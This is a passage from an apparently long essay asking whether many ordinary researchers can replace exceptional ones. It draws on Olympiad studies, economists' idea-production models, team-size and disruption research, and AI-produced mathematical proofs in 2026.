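On a bell curve, a group with a moderate lead can be dozens of times as likely to reach a very high standard, so a ratio of fifty does not mean that the gold medallists were fifty times as able.

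Agarwal and Gaule report that each point on the two hardest problems went with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, but it suggests that success on hard problems predicts research ability better than success on easier ones.

Winning a medal might itself have helped people's careers. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who just reached the score for a medal, or for a better medal, with those who just missed it. Reaching it raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of −3.5 to 6.3. So the medals may explain some of the pattern, but probably not most of it.

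Opportunity mattered too. Among contestants with the same Olympiad score, those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. The publication gap was as large as that associated with a difference of about 12 Olympiad points, or slightly more than one standard deviation. Agarwal and Gaule suggest poorer universities and lack of money as possible reasons, but contestants from poorer countries may also have trained harder to reach the same score or been less interested in a mathematical career. Score, country and year together accounted for only about 14% of the variation in publications.

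The two studies suggest that the gradient doesn't flatten at the top of the range the tests can measure. In the Olympiad data, the average logarithm of publications rises roughly in a straight line with the score, so each equal increase in score multiplies output by a similar amount, and later increases add more papers than earlier ones. But a perfect score corresponds to only about three times the publications of a score of zero. Neither study shows how many less able people it would take to match a more able one on hard problems, because the researchers counted papers and prizes without measuring how difficult each result was to obtain.

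### Could others have replaced them?

A person who produces ten times as much as her colleagues isn't necessarily ten times as hard to replace. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the measles vaccine. The estimate credits each discovery entirely to the people who made it. If somebody else would have made the same discovery three years later, the scientist's contribution was to make it three years sooner.

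The Ortega hypothesis is that great scientific discoveries depend on many small contributions by ordinary researchers. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists.

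Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by examining which work physicists cited. Even physicists whose research had little influence mostly cited work by a small elite. The Coles suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer scientists. Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff found a similar pattern in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). In the life, health, physical and social sciences, highly cited papers cited highly cited work more often than less-cited papers did.

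This supports the Newton hypothesis only if citations show what researchers relied on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987) that scientists fail to cite much of the work that influenced them. A physicist may cite a famous theory but not the people who calibrated the instruments, and when a review article summarises fifty minor papers, later papers may cite only the review. Scientists who are already famous also attract more citations, a pattern called the Matthew effect. Even if a small elite did nearly all the important work, citations don't show whether others would have done it in their absence.

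The deaths of prominent scientists provide a better test. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with the collaborators of similar stars who lived. After a star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was greatest for people who worked on similar topics, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing practical help. If a star has 50 collaborators, a 6% loss for each equals the full output of three of them, on top of the loss of the star's own future work.

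In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the specialised fields in which 452 stars were working when they died. The stars' collaborators published less in these fields afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of these newcomers came from other areas and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while the star was alive.

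So a star could be hard for close colleagues to replace while other scientists continued to advance the field, sometimes in a better direction. But these studies don't show that ordinary scientists can substitute for the ablest. The newcomers may have been exceptionally able too, and the researchers chose the stars for achievements such as funding, citations and membership of academies, not for measured ability. The stars had also already published much of their best work, which the newcomers could use. To know what a field would have lost without that work, we would need to know how soon someone else would have done it.

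## What adding researchers does to the pace of discovery

Even when no single colleague can replace a leading scientist, a larger field might reach the same discoveries a few years later. Economists have tried to measure how much faster a field or a whole economy advances when more people do research. They count researchers without measuring anyone's ability, so their studies address the effect of numbers but not of ability. But these studies cover decades of real research, whereas most experiments on groups last an hour or two.

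### An equation for new ideas

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The duplication exponent λ describes how research output responds to the number of researchers. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones.

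If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is lower, they produce fewer than twice as many because some duplicate others' work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas, since 4^0.5 = 2.

| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Researchers needed to double output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% more output | 32 times as many |
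| 0.5 | 41% more | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 68% more | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 100% more | twice as many |

A positive φ means that existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, and a negative φ means that new discoveries get harder because people have already found the easier ones. Economists mostly care about percentage growth, which is δ L^λ A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances unless the number of researchers rises. So ideas can get "harder to find" in the economists' sense even when existing knowledge helps.

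A low λ doesn't refute isotropy on its own. Suppose abler researchers are three times as productive as ordinary ones and cause no extra duplication. With λ = 0.5, it takes nine times as many ordinary researchers to match them. That is a lot more people, but if λ is the same for easy and hard problems, the ratio is too.

λ probably varies with difficulty. If ten people each have a 20% chance of solving a problem this year, the chance that at least one of them does is 89%, and doubling the group raises it only to 99%. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, doubling the group raises the chance from about 1% to about 2%. People working independently rarely duplicate one another's successes on hard problems, so λ could be close to 1 for those problems, provided that they aren't beyond everyone's ability.

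### Estimates of the duplication exponent

Published estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many of them and got an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour and lower in studies that included only rich countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, several of them from studies of patents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75.

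The main difficulty is separating λ from φ. When researchers and technology both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that

λ × growth of researchers = (1 − φ) × growth of technology

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that American research effort grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity, which economists use as a measure of A, is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It grew by 1.41% a year over the same period. These rates fit λ = 1 with φ = −2.7, which would mean that there is no duplication and new ideas get much harder to find. They fit λ = 0.2 with φ = 0.3 equally well, which would mean that duplication is severe and existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find.

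Departures from steady growth could in principle separate the two exponents, but they were too small. The correlation between the two series was 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data contain only about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the data are compatible with any value from zero to nearly 3.

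These estimates also don't hold ability fixed. If employers hire the most able researchers first, later hires will be less productive on average, and the estimated λ will be lower than it would be for equally able minds. The estimate then combines the effects of duplication and declining ability, but to assess isotropy we need the effect of duplication alone.

### Eighteen times the effort

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity per researcher across various industries, products and firms.

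They also examine the American economy as a whole. At the growth rates above, research effort rose nearly thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014, but productivity growth did not speed up, and productivity rose about two and a half times.

How much harder the ideas became depends on λ. If λ is 1, chip researchers needed 18 times the effort because each further doubling had become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, each doubling had become only about four times as hard (18^0.5 ≈ 4.2), and duplicated work accounts for the rest of the increase in effort.

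Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how we count them. Bloom and colleagues assume that growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and they define a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth. By this measure, every doubling of the transistors on a chip counts equally, although a doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand and a recent one added billions. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, Alston and Pardey (2022) accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth, but they deny that this shows ideas are getting harder to find. They challenge Bloom and colleagues' approach mainly with evidence from American agriculture, one of that paper's leading examples.

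Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, using data for the whole economy, that research effort as Bloom and colleagues measured it had no effect on productivity. It is more likely that the measure is poor than that research has no effect. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of male graduates, and much of what raises productivity may come from other sources.

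### The burden of knowledge

Later discoveries may require more people partly because researchers have to learn more before they can make them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argued that people respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on colleagues.

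He tested this on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the trend was upward in all 36 technological categories. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next. Using birth dates for about 55,000 inventors, Jones also found that the age at first invention rose by roughly 0.66 years per decade. (The inventors whose birth dates he could find were not a random sample.)

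In fields where patents built on a larger body of earlier patents, teams were bigger and inventors more specialised, but inventors were about the same age when they started. Jones argues that people avoid fields where the training is too long for the expected income, so inventors in all fields study for about the same time, and those in deeper fields master a smaller part of their subject.

The invention of the microprocessor shows how a team can depend on one person's knowledge. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. Two more people with Hoff's and Mazor's knowledge would not have replaced him.

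The burden of knowledge makes teams necessary, because no one person knows enough, but some members of a larger team only supply knowledge that a single inventor might once have had. It may also make exceptional learners more valuable, because someone who can master three specialties can combine them without having to explain each one to a colleague.

### Small teams and disruption

If teams have to grow, it matters whether large teams make the same kinds of discovery as small ones. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) concluded that they don't, based on more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the work in 2019.

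They used an index of whether a work replaces the research it builds on:

D = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R)

For a given paper, N_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. D is near 1 when later papers cite the paper but not its predecessors, which counts as disruption, and near −1 when they cite it together with its predecessors, so it develops existing work.

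Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. Part of the difference arose because different people work in large and small teams, but nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the content of their papers.

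In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) think the pattern comes mostly from the index. Larger teams cite more references. When a paper has many references, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite at least one of them too, which lowers D whether or not the paper is disruptive. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar lengths, larger teams' papers scored as more disruptive. They then devised a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The new index identified prize-winning papers better, and it also showed disruption rising with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

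Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index rates almost every important paper as disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another team had already made one from rubidium. The sodium paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier result instead of replacing it. The old index scores the sodium paper at −0.55 and the new one scores it at +0.61.

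The new index tends to give positive scores because of how it is calculated. The score against a single reference can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the new work also cite that reference. An obscure reference never has enough citations to reach that threshold, so it always gives a positive score, and most reference lists contain many obscure works. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 had positive scores on the new one.

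When Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5% with the lowest D. This is good evidence that large teams do more work that strongly develops existing ideas. It doesn't show that small teams do more of the most disruptive work, because that would require comparing papers with the highest D.

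Neither index measures how hard a problem was. The sodium experiment was difficult and still scored as development, so even if small teams are more disruptive, they may not be better at solving hard problems. The comparisons also don't hold labour constant. Wu, Wang and Evans found that ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but ten people who each wrote a paper alone would have ten chances to write one. Members of large teams may each spend less time on a paper, or the teams may attempt projects that nobody could do alone, so this result doesn't show which arrangement makes better use of researchers.

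### More people or more time

Yudkowsky thinks science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He observes that there were vastly more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he sees no comparable increase in progress. He admits that this is an impression and that he views most fields from a distance.

The equation for new ideas makes his claim exact. How far a workforce of constant size L gets in T years depends on L^λ × T. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only halves the time needed, so forty researchers take 20 years to get as far as ten get in 40. If λ were 1, people and time would be interchangeable, and the forty would need only 10 years.

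Yudkowsky considers several explanations, which he orders from the most to the least charitable towards scientists:

- Problems get harder at about the rate at which fields add scientists, so progress stays constant.
- Discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, and the serial depth of science limits how many people can usefully work at once.
- Scientists resist new ideas, and a field has to wait for the older generation to retire, as the physicist Max Planck suggested.
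- An organisation has room for only one to five "heroes". Other people who could do great work see that these positions are taken and don't try. This might explain why a startup of ten people can seem as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand.
- Universities know how to train people to publish papers, but the skill of making discoveries passes only from a few experts to their students. The number of scientists then greatly overstates the number of people doing real science.

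He finds the explanations that blame scientific institutions most plausible, though he says the sociology of science isn't his field and doubts the hero theory's mechanism. The cause matters for isotropy because better organisation could make extra researchers more useful if institutions are at fault, but it couldn't reduce a problem's serial depth. The finding that outsiders publish more in a field after its star dies gives Planck's remark some support.

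The simplest reply to Yudkowsky is his own first explanation, that scientists made the easiest discoveries first. He doubts it because progress would stay constant only if the number of scientists rose at just the right pace, and he can't see who would coordinate that. A company like Intel could plan it, but scientific fields generally take whatever funding they can get.

Steady growth doesn't require anyone to coordinate it. In the equation, if φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows steadily, technology that advances unusually fast slows down as ideas get harder to find, while technology that has fallen behind speeds up because easier ideas are still available. Growth settles at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. For the United States, that ratio is about 0.27. If it holds, permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise productivity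 about 21% above the level it would otherwise have reached, equivalent to 13 or 14 years of ordinary growth, but it would not permanently raise the growth rate.

So if ideas get harder to find, we would expect progress to stay steady even as the number of scientists grows, and this pattern isn't good evidence that people work badly in parallel. It isn't good evidence about isotropy either, because harder ideas slow down able researchers as well as ordinary ones. In a pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky sketches, even a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann does much less interesting work than von Neumann did, because the easy discoveries are gone. Isotropy depends on whether rising difficulty reduces ordinary researchers' output by a larger factor than exceptional researchers' output, and none of these statistics separate the two groups.

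### The collective brain

The strongest argument for adding researchers is that individuals owe most of their ability to other people. The behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich call a society that shares and passes on knowledge a collective brain. New ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, so a larger and better-connected population has more ideas to combine. Muthukrishna (2026) argues in *The 'lone genius' myth is wrong and it's holding back your business* that calculus builds on algebra, which people had developed over thousands of years.

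Laboratory experiments have recreated this process on a small scale. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots from those who had done them before. Over several rounds of learners, skill grew much more when people could observe five predecessors than when they could observe only one.

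In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues reported that larger groups were better at preserving and improving the tools they made in a computer game. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found that groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could make in the same time, though a group also puts in more total labour. Groups did best when they were large and only partially connected, which fits the simulations in which too much communication makes everyone search in the same place. The participants' own reasoning was also important, so the results didn't depend on group size alone.

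Not every experiment has favoured large groups. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had successive generations of participants build paper planes and measured how far the planes flew (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019). Flight distance improved most in the smaller populations. The researchers concluded that larger populations may help only under specific conditions.

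Evidence from real societies is mixed too. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Other studies have found no such link. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) explores whether contact between groups could explain the disagreement. A small group that trades with its neighbours can draw on many more people's inventions than an isolated group of the same size.

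Even if the collective brain works as Muthukrishna and Henrich believe, it replaces a better mind only indirectly. A population accumulates knowledge over generations, and its later members can solve problems that earlier members couldn't because each of them has learned more. The population has therefore improved its minds as well as added to them. This is a strong argument for having many people over a long time, but it doesn't help a field that is stuck today choose between hiring a hundred ordinary researchers and one exceptional one, since all of them inherit the same knowledge.

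### Discoveries made more than once

Muthukrishna also argues that different people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection on his own and described it in 1858, a year before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Muthukrishna concludes that someone else would have found the theory of evolution if neither Darwin nor Wallace had.

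The first conclusion is hard to deny. Wallace's existence isn't enough to establish the second, because simultaneous discovery can happen even when only two people are capable of it. Suppose two brilliant scientists each have a 50% chance of making a discovery in a given decade. The chance that both make it is 25%. If instead a thousand ordinary scientists each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that two or more make it is about 26%. Simultaneous discoveries would be about equally common in both cases, but losing two scientists would end all progress in the first and hardly matter in the second.

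Very able people made these discoveries, so the cases show that one such person can replace another, but not that a large number of less able people can. Leibniz was far better than the average mathematician. Maynard and Tao, who independently found the same way to simplify the work on prime gaps, are both among the best number theorists alive. Wallace is a better example for Muthukrishna, because he had little formal education and earned his living by collecting specimens, but he was also a gifted naturalist with years of experience in the tropics.

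The famous examples are also a biased sample. People who want to show that discoveries were inevitable choose cases with a second discoverer and leave out those where nobody else was close. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because scientists often abandon a problem once someone publishes the answer, and we never learn who would have solved it a year later.

Frequent simultaneous discovery would be evidence that individual researchers are replaceable, but also that adding more of them does less to speed up science. If several researchers would have made a discovery anyway, an extra one mostly duplicates their work, and λ is low.

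The sociologist Robert Merton thought that simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern in science, but that geniuses still mattered. In his view, a genius makes many discoveries that other scientists would eventually have made separately, and so does the work of a considerable number of them. On this account, a large enough field can replace a genius over a whole career, because different people can each make one of the discoveries. The field doesn't need a group that can solve a problem none of its members could solve alone.

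## What a steep ability gradient implies for teams and lone geniuses

Merton's "considerable number" of scientists could be five or five thousand. To see what it depends on, we can combine the effects of numbers and ability in one formula:

output = N^λ · e^(k × ability)

N is the number of people, λ is the duplication exponent, and ability is measured in standard deviations above the average. The constant k describes the ability gradient, so each extra standard deviation multiplies a person's output by e^k, which is about 2.7 if k is 1 and 1.35 if k is 0.3.

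Someone 3 standard deviations above average in ability produces e^(3k) times as much as an average person, and a group of N average people produces N^λ times as much. The group therefore matches that person when N = e^(3k/λ).

| Gradient | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (k = 0.3) | 2.5 people | 6 people |
| Steep (k = 1) | 20 people | 400 people |

These values of k and λ are only illustrations. The Olympiad results correspond to a k of about 0.3 for publications and 0.5 for citations, but contestants are a highly selected group. The answer also depends heavily on λ. With λ at 0.2, the average of published estimates, it would take 90 people under the flat gradient and more than 3 million under the steep one.

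The formula applies λ only to the number of people. This makes sense for a lone genius, who doesn't duplicate her own work. In a field full of geniuses, though, each might duplicate as much of the others' work as twenty ordinary researchers would. λ would then apply to ability too and cancel out, so replacing each genius would take 20 people or 2.5, regardless of λ.

The formula has no term for difficulty, so using it means assuming that intelligence is isotropic. We can drop that assumption by letting k and λ change as problems get harder. Suppose k is 0.3 and λ is 0.5 on routine problems, and both are 1 on hard ones, where independent workers rarely duplicate one another's successes. The number of people needed then rises from 6 on routine problems to 20 on hard ones. If k rose to 1 but λ stayed at 0.5, the number would rise to 400.

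### Whom to hire and when to add people

Suppose a laboratory can hire either three average researchers or, for the same money, one who is 2 standard deviations higher in ability. Under the steep gradient, she produces 7.4 times as much as one average researcher, so she is much better value. Under the flat gradient, she produces only 1.8 times as much, and the three are better value if λ is 1, meaning they don't duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, the three together produce only 1.7 times as much as one, so she is slightly better value.

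A steep gradient also makes it worth searching longer for the right person. If ability follows a bell curve and total output is the sum of individual outputs, the most able tenth of a population produces 39% of the total when k is 1, but only 16% when k is 0.3. When the gradient is steep, a laboratory that fills its posts quickly with whoever applies may miss most of the output it could have had.

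The gradient also affects how much support an able person should get. Suppose someone 3 standard deviations above average spends half her week on paperwork. Having someone else do it adds as much output as ten average researchers under the steep gradient, but only as much as 1.2 under the flat one (with λ = 1). A full-time assistant is an excellent investment in the first case and barely worth the salary in the second.

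If λ is below 1 and nobody needs the answer soon, hiring one person on a long contract is better than hiring two people on short contracts, because duplication reduces the value of extra people but not of extra years.

The formula fails for problems that people of a given ability can't solve at all. Because e^(k × ability) is never zero, it still gives some number of them who would be enough. A team of such people needs someone abler or someone with different methods, and more time helps only if the members use it to learn something new.

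Managers can rarely tell whether a stuck team is unable to solve a problem or just has a very small chance of solving it, so it seems wise to bring in a few people with different methods before doubling the team's size. Adding more people makes sense once somebody has found a workable approach and the problem splits into easier parts, as happened with prime gaps after Zhang's proof.

### A thousand Einsteins or ten thousand average scientists

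People sometimes ask whether 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more to science than 10,000 average scientists. If ability follows a bell curve and an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, as in Bostrom's example, he stands about 6.4 standard deviations above the average person. Suppose the average scientist stands 1.4 standard deviations above the average person, so the gap between the two is 5. The table shows the total output of the 1,000 Einsteins divided by that of the 10,000 average scientists.

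| Gradient | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (k = 0.3) | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Steep (k = 1) | 15 | 47 |

The Einsteins win in three of the four cases. But the formula assumes that the gradient stays the same over all 5 standard deviations, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that the Einsteins differ from one another as much as the average scientists do.

Which group is better also depends on the kind of work. Chemists often have to run many experiments, and a reaction takes as long for an Einstein as for anyone else. The 10,000 average scientists are probably the better choice for cataloguing species or testing thousands of compounds, and the Einsteins for a theoretical problem that has defeated everyone so far.

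### Humans and chimpanzees

The gap in achievements between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than any gap between people. Better brains are one possible explanation, but Yudkowsky pointed out that humans are also much more numerous and communicate much better. The more of the gap we attribute to numbers or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains.

Someone who attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to better brains can answer that numbers and communication would not have been enough. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. But no single human brain produced electric power either. Speech and writing let people accumulate knowledge across populations and centuries, and a species can only start doing that once. If that accumulation explains most of the gap, improving brains further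 might bring no comparable gain.

Someone who argues for better brains can reply that humans may have only just begun to accumulate knowledge efficiently, and that thousands of telepathic Einsteins, for example, could do it far better. But the first improvements in sharing knowledge might still have been the most valuable. A thousand individuals who share 1% of what they learn could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. The printing press is a difficulty for this view, because it came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger gains than either.

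Yudkowsky also considers whether humans have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can think about anything. He finds this less convincing, because some people probably can't understand linear algebra at all. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate von Neumann by hand by following instructions on an endless paper tape, but would still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed some important thresholds, but suspects that others remain.

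It's hard to divide the credit because each cause depends on the other. Humans outnumber chimpanzees by more than 10,000 to one, so with λ = 0.5, numbers alone would multiply output by more than 100. But eight billion chimpanzees would not have completed any part of a Moon programme, because they are below a ceiling, where the formula doesn't apply.

The comparison is good evidence that more minds can't make up for a very large gap in ability. It is much weaker evidence about gaps between people, because nearly all people can use language and learn from others. An average mathematician has far more in common with von Neumann than with a chimpanzee, though linear algebra shows that people have ceilings too.

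### Great minds and whole economies

If most of humanity's power lies in its numbers and shared knowledge, no single mind should matter much. Yudkowsky describes the view that any one artificial mind would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people. He attributes it roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.

Hanson made a related argument in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. By 1962 Engelbart understood that people could use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few brilliant insights were enough to pull far ahead of everyone else, this team should have done so. Instead it lost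 most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled through time and seen a modern computer. The conclusion is plausible for tools, but one team that ran out of money is weak evidence for it. We don't know what Engelbart's group would have built with another twenty years of funding. Developing software is also more like checking invoices than proving a theorem, because many small improvements add up.

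Hanson also listed conditions under which the best of several competing firms would pull far ahead of the rest, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. Leaks of information and shared standards reduce the leader's advantage, because others can copy what works. The same conditions help explain when an exceptional person is hard to replace. She has an advantage when a proof depends on one unusual idea, or when nobody else in her field can follow what she is doing. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself.

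He also argued that a headcount greatly exaggerates civilisation's power to solve any particular problem. Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists work on something else. They spend years in school learning what others already know, communicate slowly and have to sleep. He thinks civilisation is "not all that impressive" after subtracting all this. These points reduce the effective number of people, perhaps by a very large factor, but they don't show that ability matters more than numbers. Yudkowsky credits Hanson with habitually asking why an artificial mind would not face the same obstacles as people, and calls the question wise, though he often disagrees about the answer.

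Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean one individual's cognitive abilities, or the capacity to achieve a wide range of goals, which a whole society can have. Our brains are no larger than those of people 20,000 years ago, but our society can do far more because we have inherited better tools, institutions and knowledge. People who emphasise society's capacity tend to think progress has many bottlenecks, such as energy, instruments and materials, and that even a great increase in individual ability would relieve only one of them. People who emphasise individual ability reply that somebody had to think of each tool we inherited.

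Both could be right about different problems. Mathematicians need little equipment, so a steep ability gradient should be easiest to see in mathematics, and the growth of whole economies is least informative there.

### A few extreme minds or many very able ones

People who hope to raise human intelligence by medical or genetic means disagree about whom they should try to produce. On one view, ability becomes so much more powerful at the very top that a single person 7 standard deviations above average could solve problems that nobody else can. Supporters cite general relativity. They think Einstein found it years before other physicists would have, and that a large project could not have sped up the discovery.

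Others would prefer many slightly less able people to a single genius. One person has only one pair of hands and one train of thought, and she might not want to work on the problems other people care about. Many very able people would also bring more approaches, and the Manhattan Project needed a large number of such people.

Under the formula, a thousand people at 4 standard deviations would usually outdo one person at 7. The single person wins only if k is above 2.3 when λ is 1, or above 1.15 when λ is 0.5. Both thresholds are higher than the value of k used here for a steep gradient. The argument for aiming at the extreme therefore holds only if the gradient gets steeper towards the top or an important problem has a ceiling between 4 and 7.

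A bell curve would put only about eight living people at 6 or more standard deviations above the mean, and one person in 780 billion at 7 or more, so there are too few people to measure the gradient in that range. General relativity is a single case, and we can't rerun history without Einstein to see whether others would have found it.

The gradient also affects whom to enhance. Suppose a treatment adds 2 standard deviations to an average person but only 0.3 to someone already 6 above average, because the easy improvements are used up. If people's outputs can be summed and k is 1, treating the person at 6 adds as much output as treating 22 average people. If k is 0.3, it adds less than treating one average person.

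### The AI proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI models proved many theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. If intelligence were isotropic, large numbers of weaker models should have been able to replace the stronger models that found these proofs, about as easily on the hardest theorems as on the others. If there were a steep gradient or a ceiling, many problems would be solved quickly once a strong enough model tried them.

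OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single AI agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of computing, very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. That is far too little for a large team of agents. One strong mind working alone was enough to get results on hundreds of problems that whole communities of mathematicians had left open.

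This looks like a steep gradient, but speed or knowledge of every field's literature could produce the same pattern. The model also solved only 9% of the problems with one attempt at each. Nobody has published how many of the rest it would solve with a hundred more attempts, and we can't infer much about that from the 9%.

The hardest results seem to have taken much more work. OpenAI had earlier solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, with 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links the October results to the same internal model. One of those results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie. It did not come from the standard procedure either, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

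So numbers may help a great deal on very hard problems, at least when each mind is already very able. But we don't know whether a single agent with a few more weeks would have solved Navier–Stokes, or whether 10,000 copies of an older model could have. The swarm was made up of strong minds, so its success doesn't show that many weak minds can replace a strong one.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has the same limitation. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture more than fifteen years ago. It concerns low-degree polynomials that take many yes-or-no variables and have values between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. This implies that on most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data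 than ordinary computers need. Specialists had built research programmes around the conjecture and proved special cases, one as recently as August 2026.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. PSI mentions "instances" of the model but doesn't say how many there were. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much the surrounding system contributed compared with the model. He was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include the conjecture and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved. He also thinks people would very likely have proved it within some more years, so it was probably within human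 mathematicians' reach.

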